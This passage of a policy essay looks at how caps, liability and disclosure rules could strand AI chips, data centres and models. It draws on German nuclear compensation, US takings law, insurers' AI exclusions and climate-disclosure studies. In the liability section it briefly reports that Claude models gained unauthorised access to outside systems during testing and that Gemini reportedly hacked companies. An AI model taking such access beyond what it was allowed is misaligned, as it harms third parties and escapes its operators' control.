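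In the last row, an owner who never trained a model still loses more than a fifth of the site's value. Such owners would have a reason to oppose a strict cap even though it forbids nothing they do.

Losses could differ widely between sites, despite the averages. A company may use only 7% of its compute for final training runs but concentrate them on one remote campus. If all the work on that campus is barred, half the chips can be moved to other work, and the price falls by 2%, the loss there is 51%. The campus's lender would be in serious trouble, while the company as a whole would be barely affected.

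### What Germany paid to close its reactors

The owner's final loss also depends on compensation (C in the stranding formula). Germany's exit from nuclear power is a useful precedent because the government ended a lawful business for safety reasons and the owners took the matter to the country's highest court.

A 2002 law set how much electricity each German reactor could still produce. In late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives by twelve years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament voted on 30 June to reverse the extension. The new law took effect that August, closing eight reactors at once and setting closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

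E.ON, RWE and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall challenged the law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could end nuclear power, and that the state had not expropriated the companies because it had not acquired their property. But the court found the law unfair to them in two respects. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up all the electricity allowances they had held since 2002, and companies that had invested in their reactors after the 2010 extension had relied on a promise that parliament then broke. The court did not require compensation for the extra years of operation that parliament had granted in 2010 and taken back in 2011.

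Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed, and in 2020 the court told it to legislate again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million. Vattenfall also dropped an international arbitration case seeking more than €4 billion.

The settlement came almost ten years after the law, or twice the working life of an AI chip. A payment ten years away is worth 53% of its face value today at an interest rate of 6.5%, and 25% at 15%, roughly the rate CoreWeave paid in October. A neocloud might also go bankrupt long before the money arrived.

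The court's reasoning would also exclude most AI investments, because the court protected money that companies had spent in reliance on a specific legal right. Governments have encouraged AI companies to build, but speeches in favour of data centres do not create a legal right as a production allowance does. A developer would have a better case if the government had approved its model under something like the MONITOR Act and then banned it without new evidence of danger.

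Compensation is even harder to get when owners had fair warning. In 2019, the Netherlands passed a law that banned burning coal for electricity from 2030. RWE and another German company, Uniper, had opened new coal plants there only a few years earlier and sought compensation. A court in The Hague rejected their claims in 2022, finding that the companies could have foreseen such a measure and had reasonable time to adjust. AI executives have publicly called for limits on their own industry since September 2026, so their companies would struggle to argue that a cap was unforeseeable.

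### What American law would require

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can be a taking if it goes too far, but owners seldom win such cases.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewery owner challenged a state ban on alcohol, saying his building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. That is a loss of at least 75%, compared with 44% in the illustration. The court awarded him nothing because the state was preventing what it considered a harm to the public. In 1915 the court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that one landowner said cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

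Courts now mostly use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether the government owes an owner compensation for a rule that reduces a property's value. They weigh the owner's financial loss, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the kind of action the government took. An AI company that lost half the value of a site would probably fail on financial loss alone, since courts have often rejected claims over larger losses. The government would also argue that a safety rule was always likely for a new and closely watched technology.

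The US Supreme Court requires the government to pay compensation when a rule leaves land with no economically beneficial use, with narrow exceptions. It established this in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which a coastal-protection law stopped the owner of two beachfront plots from building homes there. A data centre that could still run finished models would not qualify. The court also said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should be aware that new rules might make it worthless, which weakens the case for compensating owners of chips and model weights.

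Owners have a stronger claim if the government seizes the property itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court required compensation for raisins that growers had to hand over to the government under a price-support program. A law that confiscated chips would therefore cost the government much more than one that restricted their use. MIRI's draft relies mainly on monitoring.

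Explicit government promises matter in the United States as well. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation only for pesticide data it had given regulators while the law guaranteed confidentiality. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the court held the government liable for breaking agreements with savings banks after Congress changed the accounting rules behind those agreements. An AI company with a federal contract or a lease on federal land might have a similar claim, depending on how the agreement dealt with later changes in the law.

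### Whether governments should pay anyway

A government can choose to compensate owners even if no court would require it to. This could make a cap easier to pass, because owners with less to lose have less reason to fight it. Germany did this when it legislated the end of coal power, agreeing in advance to pay the two main lignite companies €4.35 billion.

Bloomberg's and London Business School's spending figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $1.3 trillion. If that money was split between chips and buildings in the same proportions as at the invented site, what it bought would be worth about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2026. Under the table's assumptions, a ban on all frontier AI training and experiments would destroy about 36% of that value, or $380 billion, while a cap on final training runs would destroy less than $40 billion. Full compensation for the ban would cost taxpayers more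 than a hundred times as much as the nuclear settlement.

Compensation also changes what companies build. In 1984 Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that owners who expect full payment invest too much in property that the government may later need to take, because they ignore that risk. A developer guaranteed full compensation would have no reason to choose a site near a city, where other tenants could use it, over a remote training campus, even if it thought a cap was likely.

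A cut-off date would reduce this problem. Congress could promise to cover part of the loss on chips and buildings that companies had ordered before a bill's introduction, and nothing on later orders. Investors would then have a reason to check, before lending to the next campus, how it could be used if the bill passed. The promise would have to be credible. German companies that invested after the 2010 extension saw parliament reverse it within months.

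## Liability claims and the loss of insurance cover

A government can also make developers liable for the harm their products do, without banning any chip or model. A developer would then withdraw a model if the damages it expected to pay exceeded what the model earned, or if customers left because no insurer would cover their use of it. Developers have already paid large sums in lawsuits over AI, but no frontier model appears to have left the market for either reason.

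### When damages exceed earnings

A developer gains from keeping a model on sale as long as

M > N × q × L

Here M is the model's yearly profit before damages, N the number of users, q the chance that a user wins a claim over a year's use, and L the average payment. Suppose a model makes a yearly profit of $1.2 billion before damages and has 400 million users, and the developer pays an average of $3 million per successful claim. The developer breaks even if one user in a million wins a claim each year. Above that rate, the developer has to raise the price, make the model safer or stop selling it.

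Only liability for future use affects whether a model is worth running, because withdrawing the model does not cancel claims over past use. A huge judgment for past conduct could therefore bankrupt a developer and leave its shareholders with nothing. The model would not be stranded, since a new owner would still want to run it. Chips are even less likely to be stranded, because their owner can rent them to another developer.

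The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, supports strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. It argues that this only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The argument is weaker when a developer keeps little of the value it creates. If a model creates $10 billion of value a year, including $1 billion of profit for its developer, and causes $2 billion of harm, society gains $8 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion a year and would withdraw the model unless customers accepted a higher price.

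Loss of insurance can drive customers away before anyone sues. Suppose an AI tool saves a hospital $2 million a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of a $30 million judgment. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, and if a policy costs $500,000 a year, the hospital still gains $1.5 million. Without a policy, it risks a judgment that could close it, so it may well cancel the tool. Lenders also often require borrowers to stay insured, but for a data centre this mostly means cover for fire and other physical damage, which insurers still sell.

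### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment so far was for past conduct. In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

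Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments over two years and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them, but it kept its models. The settlement covers only its past conduct, so authors can still sue over what the models write.

The models survived largely because William Alsup, then the judge in the case, ruled in 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, although acquiring the books from pirate sites was not. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, so if he had ruled against the training itself, the authors could have argued that the weights were such copies.

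US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, without proof of financial loss. For 482,000 books, that is between $362 million and $72 billion, and the maximum was about 40% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation in September 2025. A jury would probably have awarded far less, but the risk gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. The $1.5 billion settlement equalled more than three months of its revenue at the time, and twelve days at its May 2026 rate.

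Copyright owners have brought dozens of such cases, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). A developer can avoid similar claims in future by buying or licensing its data. This raises the cost of the next model but doesn't strand the current one.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lawsuits over deaths threaten a model's future earnings more, because the plaintiffs object to how the product behaves. The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product, at least for claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others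 for undisclosed sums.

OpenAI now faces the most suits. In June 2026 a mother sued, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). On 16 October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old and the others over harm to mental health. Later that month Bowen Wan's parents sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

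Eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims echo those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. State cases can do more damage to a product than private ones because, besides money, a state can seek an order that changes how the company serves children.

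The number of people who might sue is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a thousand of these cases led to a successful $5 million claim, the claims would total $6 billion. This illustrative rate is probably much too high, because suicide usually has several causes and a family has to show that the chatbot was one of them. OpenAI can also lower the rate by changing how its models respond, without withdrawing any of them.

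### New liability rules

Suing will soon become easier in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

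The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and member states can no longer cap the total, which the 1985 version allowed. The directive does not cover copyright claims or purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A model on sale before the deadline stays under the old rules until an update changes it substantially, so the directive mainly affects the value of future models.

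US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites this disagreement as the reason for its model bill on product liability. California's SB 53 did not settle the question. According to the California State Senate's summary, the law imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

Proposals in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act would give some developers immunity, but AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, such as the victims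 of a cyberattack, to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this an ambitious liability regime. Anthropic has already disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google has said that Gemini hacked three companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. A hacked company has no contract with the developer and would struggle to show that anyone intended the attack, so the clause would close a gap in liability.

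Liability also has support in the US administration, which rejected a slowdown. On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). An investor who thinks the current White House will block any cap on training should still allow for larger damages awards.

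A liability rule also determines which companies bear the loss. Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a frontier developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. Companies that supply infrastructure or build products on the model would be exempt, and contracts requiring them to cover the developer's losses would be void. Data-centre owners would therefore lose money only if their tenant failed. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years, even for versions that others had modified. Because the developer earns little from a published model, it would probably stop publishing its most capable ones.

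### Which insurers have excluded AI

Insurers have started to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's wording, for policies that protect directors and professionals, excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it could leave a director without cover in a fraud case because someone used a chatbot to write one of the emails. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Another insurer, Mosaic, declined to cover large language models, and one of its managers called their outputs "too much of a black box".

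Verisk, which drafts standard forms for much of the US insurance industry, published optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Most businesses buy these policies as basic cover against injuring other people or damaging their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. In July 2026, the trade paper Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. Because the forms are optional, their publication doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

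Some insurers sell the cover that others exclude. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a similar policy in 2025, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market. The policy can pay damages and legal costs if, for example, a chatbot's error rate rises after the customer buys it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits AI agents and offers up to $50 million of cover for those that pass.

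These sums would cover one large judgment against a business that uses AI, but only a small part of a frontier developer's potential liability. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

Insurers hesitate because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If a single flaw in a shared model would cause all the losses at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. It would need far more capital to sell the same policies. Kevin Kalinich of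 the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

### Could AI become the next asbestos?

Asbestos shows how far liability can go. Manufacturers put the mineral in insulation, brake pads and building materials for decades because it was cheap and fireproof. Its fibres cause lung disease and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1973 a US appeals court upheld a verdict that made manufacturers strictly liable to a worker they had failed to warn, and thousands of others then sued.

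Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It had a net worth of about $1.1 billion and was profitable before the cost of claims, but it faced 16,500 suits and expected future claims to cost about $2 billion. It left bankruptcy in 1988 after giving much of its stock to a trust for victims, greatly diluting the old shareholders. The trust ran short of cash within two years and now pays about 5% of the value of each claim. The factories kept operating throughout, and Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001.

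By 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims against American companies, at a total cost of $70 billion, according to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt. Insurers paid much of this cost under old policies that did not exclude asbestos, and the losses nearly destroyed Lloyd's.

The asbestos mines and product lines fared worse than the factories, although the United States had no general ban in force. The Environmental Protection Agency issued one in 1989, but a court overturned most of it in 1991. By then American consumption of asbestos had already fallen by about 95% from its 1973 peak, partly because workplace limits had become stricter and manufacturers wanted to avoid further claims.

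Claims over chatbot injuries probably won't follow the same course as asbestos claims. Asbestos causes almost all mesothelioma, whereas a chatbot is seldom the only possible cause of a suicide. Asbestos victims also fell ill long after exposure, so companies built up decades of liability before the claims arrived. People harmed by a chatbot usually know within months, so the developer can correct the fault while it still owes comparatively little.

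Copyright claims resemble asbestos claims more closely, because lists of downloaded files can identify hundreds of thousands of claimants with nearly identical cases. The maximum damages in Anthropic's case were $72 billion, slightly more than all asbestos claims had cost by 2002, before adjusting for inflation. A cyberattack by an AI agent could also cause damages on that scale within days, because it could reach thousands of companies through the same software.

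### If the developer cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that an owner who could not pay for the worst accidents would take too little care to prevent them, which he called the judgment-proof problem. The developer's expected payment is

p × min(H, A)

where p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, H the harm and A the developer's assets. With a 1% chance of $1 trillion of harm and $100 billion of assets, society's expected loss is $10 billion a year and the developer's is $1 billion. If the model earns $5 billion a year, the developer keeps selling it, although it would withdraw the model if it had to pay in full. Liability is therefore least likely to strand the most dangerous models.

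After such a catastrophe, lenders with collateral would collect first, and the victims would share what was left with other creditors, including the cloud companies that had signed long compute contracts with the developer. Taxpayers would probably cover some of the remaining losses. Cloud companies could rent the idle servers to other customers, unless the government imposed emergency limits on AI.

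One remedy is to charge developers for near misses while they can still pay. The Institute for Law & AI argues that they should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The standard answer to Shavell's problem is to require insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of cover. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the owners contribute to a pool, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors.

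The nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five of them would have to contribute $20 billion each to raise $100 billion, a tenth of the loss in the example. If a law required cover on that scale and no insurer would sell it, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

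## What climate-risk disclosure changed

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, while a disclosure rule only requires it to tell investors how exposed it is and lets them decide what to do about it. Supporters of climate disclosure hoped this would prevent the sudden losses that Carbon Tracker had warned of. After a decade, the best studies suggest that mandatory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 8%, at least for a couple of years. The evidence that it changed share prices is much weaker.

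### Carney's theory

Mark Carney spoke to insurers at Lloyd's of London on 29 September 2015, when he was governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies. In the speech, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, he argued that the worst climate damage will come after the period most decision-makers consider (Carney, 2015). Central banks look about two years ahead when setting interest rates and at most about a decade ahead when watching for financial crises. By the time climate change becomes a pressing financial problem, it may be too late to deal with it cheaply.

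Carney proposed that companies report the carbon intensity of their assets and their plans for a low-carbon economy. Investors who expected strict climate policy could then sell their holdings in the most exposed companies, and those who doubted it could buy them. Prices would adjust gradually as opinions changed, instead of collapsing all at once in what he called a climate "Minsky moment". If this worked, exposed companies would find it harder to raise money and would build fewer assets that later rules could strand.

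In the stranding formula E = p × S, disclosure helps investors estimate S, the loss if a rule takes effect, but gives them little information about p, the chance that it does. Suppose investors think a strict rule would cost a company $200 million, and the company reveals that the true figure is $1 billion. If they put the chance of the rule at 20%, the expected loss rises by $160 million. If they put it at 1%, the expected loss rises by only $8 million, and the share price hardly moves.

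Carney said that markets would adjust early only if government policy was credible. He suggested that governments publish a minimum and maximum path for future carbon prices, but few have done so.

Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, and more than 90% of the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, took part in at least one. But investors could not easily compare the results, so Carney proposed that an industry-led group write a single voluntary standard, as a similar group had done for banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

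The Financial Stability Board created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in December 2015, with Michael Bloomberg as chair. In June 2017 the task force recommended eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The disclosure most relevant to stranded assets, listed under strategy, is a description of how a company's business would cope in different climate scenarios, including one in which governments hold warming to 2 °C or less.

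### What companies reported when they could choose

The task force quickly won support. In a 2019 speech published by the Bank of England, Carney said its supporters included three-quarters of the world's most systemically important banks and eight of the ten largest asset managers. Together, the financial firms that backed it managed almost $110 trillion.

Declaring support required almost nothing, however. In its last report, in October 2023, the task force found that 58% of the large companies it reviewed had made at least five of the eleven disclosures for 2022, but only 4% had made all eleven. They most often left out how their strategy would hold up in different scenarios, which is what an investor worried about stranded assets would most want to know.

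Julia Bingler and colleagues examined this selectiveness in 2022. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on thousands of sentences from climate disclosures to recognise which of the task force's headings a passage belonged to. They used it to analyse reports by companies that supported the task force, and concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that the companies chose to report mainly information that mattered little to investors.

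A second study by Bingler and colleagues, published in 2024, applied a similar model to 14,584 annual reports that large companies issued between 2010 and 2020. The researchers measured what share of each company's climate commitments were vague instead of specific. Companies that had volunteered climate disclosures had a larger share of vague commitments, and companies with a larger share had faster-growing emissions. Only pressure from investors who targeted particular companies was linked to less vagueness.

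These methods measure what companies wrote without checking whether it was true, and a company can still break a specific promise. The studies show that investors could not take support for the task force as a sign of good reporting, but not that joining made companies vaguer. Companies chose whether to join, and those under the most public criticism may have joined first.

### Two studies of compulsory reporting

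Evidence on compulsory reporting is more reliable, because a law applies to companies whether or not they want to report. The two most informative studies examine a British law and an American one. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) covers listed British companies, and *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) covers American industrial plants.

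| | British companies | American plants |
|---|---|---|
| What the law required | Total emissions in the annual report, from late 2013 | Emissions by plant, and often by process, from 2010; the government published them from January 2012 |
| Comparison group | 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU | Canadian plants, about a tenth of the sample |
| Years studied | 2009–2018 | 2010–2013 |
| Source of the data | Verified records from the EU carbon market | Plants' own reports, with electronic checks |
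| Already public? | Yes, but scattered site by site | Mostly not |
| Estimated cut in emissions | 8% | 7.9% |

Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how emissions changed in the group that the law covered, then removes the change in a similar group that it did not cover:

effect = (after ÷ before, covered group) ÷ (after ÷ before, comparison group) − 1

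If emissions at the covered companies fall from 100 to 90 while those at the comparison companies fall from 100 to 98, the effect is 90 ÷ 98 − 1, or about −8%. The comparison removes influences that both groups share, such as a recession. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the law, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

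### How far to trust the 8%

The British study has unusually good data, because independent verifiers had checked every site's emissions for the EU carbon market both before and after the law. The two groups' trends also matched for three years beforehand. The study's main weakness is that it covers only 24 companies subject to the law, all British, so anything else that affected British industry after 2013 would look like an effect of the law. The law also required companies to report on other environmental matters, which may have influenced them.

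The estimate depends heavily on choices about the sample. A 2020 draft by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14–18%. The final version leaves out sites that closed permanently or temporarily, since they might have done so for other reasons. Attributing those closures to the law would have raised the estimate to roughly 25%. The margin of error on the 8% figure runs from about 2% to 12%, which is probably too narrow because the usual calculations are unreliable when every covered company comes from one country.

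The cut also lasted only about two years before the gap between British companies' emissions and the comparison group's closed. Over five years, an 8% cut that lasted two years would avoid 16% of one year's emissions, compared with 40% for a permanent cut. The comparison group may have contributed to the convergence, because large companies elsewhere in the EU had to publish more about their environmental record from 2017, but the gap had begun to close before then.

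Cheap gas is the obvious rival explanation for the American plants, because fracking gave factories a reason to switch from oil and coal at about the time the government published the data. Tomar controlled for regional gas prices and for trends in each industry, and left out power stations, where gas made the biggest difference. The Canadian plants are a reasonable comparison because the two countries' energy markets are closely linked, but there were few of them and they emitted roughly twice as much on average as the American ones. He had only two years of data before publication and two after, though the result held when he extended the period to 2016.

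Plants might also have reported lower emissions without making real cuts. No outside auditor checked the reports, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme, had never penalised anyone under it. Tomar's other results make this less likely. Companies with American plants raised their capital spending by about 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian ones. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, although this estimate loses statistical significance when he includes all his controls. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement that cannot easily move production abroad, so offshoring does not explain them.

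The two studies have different weaknesses but reach similar results, which is good evidence that mandatory reporting cut emissions. Their figures are nearly identical partly by coincidence, since the British estimate changed considerably between drafts. Tomar cites other studies of reporting rules that found cuts of 7% and 12%.

The cuts are small compared with what climate targets require. The 24 British companies together emitted about 19 million tonnes a year, so an 8% cut would save about 1.5 million tonnes. Britain's total emissions in 2014 were 514 million tonnes.

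Neither study tests whether disclosure prevents stranding. A factory can cut its emissions by 8% by tuning its boilers and replacing old equipment, and still become worthless under a strict carbon rule. The extra capital spending in America may have increased the amount at risk, if companies spent it on plants that such a rule would close. Carney's theory depends on investors moving money away from exposed assets, so share prices provide a more direct test.

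### Did investors reprice carbon?

Investors who worry about a risk pay less for a share, so they earn more on it if the risk does not materialise. Suppose they expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. If they want a 7% return, they will pay $102.80 today. If the company's emissions worry them and they want 10%, they will pay only $100. A higher average return on the shares of high emitters, known as a carbon premium, would therefore suggest that investors had priced in the risk.

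Bolton and Kacperczyk (2020), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found a carbon premium in the United States. Companies with higher total emissions, or faster-growing emissions, earned higher returns after the researchers controlled for size and other characteristics that predict returns. In the 2021 published version, a company whose direct emissions were one standard deviation above the average earned about 1.8 percentage points more a year, roughly a quarter of the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe bonds.

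The premium may result from how emissions are estimated. Many companies do not report their emissions, so data vendors estimate them. *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found higher returns only for companies with high estimated emissions, not for those that disclosed high emissions. The estimates closely follow financial measures such as sales, so the apparent premium may mostly reflect how well a business was doing. The premium also disappeared when the paper measured emissions relative to company size.

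Bolton and Kacperczyk defend total emissions as the better measure, arguing that governments are most likely to regulate the companies that emit the most. This is a fair point, because a carbon tax is charged per tonne, not per dollar of sales. But it does not explain why the premium is missing among companies that disclosed their own figures, where the effect should be clearest under Carney's theory.

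Later studies have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In 2025 Shaojun Zhang pointed out that emissions figures reach investors long after the year they describe, and that companies with growing sales tend to emit more. After allowing for the delay, he found that carbon-intensive American companies had recently earned lower returns than cleaner ones. Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2024) corrected for measurement errors in earlier tests and found that investors price emissions relative to company size. Most of the effect came from a few industries that contain "super emitters".

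Low returns for high emitters are also hard to interpret, because share prices fall while investors are raising the return they require. In the example above, the share falls 2.7% as the required return rises from 7% to 10%, and only then starts to earn more. Average returns over a period of growing concern therefore combine the fall with the higher returns that follow, and no study of them can fully separate the two.

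Tomar's study includes a cleaner test, because the American data became public on a known day. He compared the shares of companies that the data showed to be heavy emitters for their industry with the shares of lighter emitters. The two groups' returns around January 2012 did not differ significantly. Investors may still have taken the information into account. Congress had recently abandoned a national carbon price, so p was close to zero and even a big surprise about S should have had little effect.

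Option prices fit this explanation. Emirhan Ilhan, Zacharias Sautner and Grigory Vilkov reported in 2021 that options protecting against a steep fall in a share price cost more for carbon-intensive companies. That extra cost shrank after the 2016 election of Donald Trump, who had promised to undo climate rules. Investors seem to have known which companies were exposed, and to have revised their estimates of the risk when the chance of regulation changed.

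### How the reporting rules shrank

Governments nonetheless moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting, and many have since turned back. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. According to Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, it covered board oversight of climate risk, companies' direct emissions and those from the electricity they buy, outside checks on those figures, and the financial effects of severe weather. Opponents sued immediately.

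No company ever had to comply with the SEC's climate disclosure rule. The SEC suspended it on 4 April 2024 and, after the change of president, stopped defending it in court on 27 March 2025 (Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) gives both dates). The agency then asked the judges to decide the case anyway. They refused in September 2025 and told the agency that it was responsible for either defending the rule or changing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025).

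On 29 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to withdraw the whole rule, calling it a dramatic overreach of its legal authority and bad policy. It added in its press release that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Managers of public pension funds objected that the rule would provide valuable information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The SEC does not appear to have held its final vote by early December.

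Under a separate plan, the agency would make it harder for shareholders to put climate proposals to a vote at company meetings (Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). These votes are not binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. Bingler's second study suggests that targeted pressure from investors makes climate commitments more specific. If so, this change may matter as much as the loss of the rule.

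Individual states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 253 requires many large companies that do business there to report their emissions, with the first reports due on 10 August 2026. New York, New Jersey, Illinois, Colorado and Washington are considering similar laws, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026). A companion California law, SB 261, requires reports on climate-related financial risk along the lines set out by the TCFD. A federal appeals court suspended the law in November 2025 while considering a challenge to it.

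The European Union had the most ambitious disclosure rules and has cut them the most. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would have covered about 50,000 companies, but in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Even an earlier, milder proposal would have removed about 80% of the companies. The EU's advisers on reporting standards also recommended dropping 61% of the compulsory data points.

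The task force's work continues in IFRS S2, an international standard published in June 2023 by the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body to the one that writes accounting rules for most countries outside the United States. The task force disbanded that October. IFRS S2 keeps the four headings and adds emissions from suppliers and customers. Companies applying it also report the amount and percentage of their assets vulnerable to transition risk, which comes closer to a figure for S than anything in the British or American laws.

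The standard binds companies only where a government adopts it. By mid-2025, 36 countries and territories had adopted it or were preparing to. In most of them, companies have reported under it for a year or two at most, so researchers cannot yet tell whether the reported figure for vulnerable assets influences investment. Companies also have a lot of discretion over which assets they count as vulnerable.

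### Which parts of disclosure changed behaviour

Tomar's results suggest that measuring emissions is not enough to make companies cut them. This qualifies the closing line of Carney's speech, a version of the saying that companies manage what they measure. American plants began measuring their emissions in 2010 and sent the figures privately to the EPA, but Tomar found no significant cut until the agency published them two years later. Nobody had measured the plants' emissions in 2008 and 2009, so this comparison relies on his statistical estimates for those years and is less certain than his main result.

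Publication seems to have worked by letting plants compare themselves with each other. According to SMU Cox, Tomar's business school, he found that managers used the data to see how their plants ranked, though he had expected investors, campaigners and regulators to press companies directly. Plants that were dirtier than their local rivals in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. Their ranking in the 2011 figures, which nobody outside the EPA could yet see, did not predict the cuts. The spread of emissions within industries also narrowed by 20–31%, and the cuts were larger at companies that regularly looked up their rivals' financial filings.

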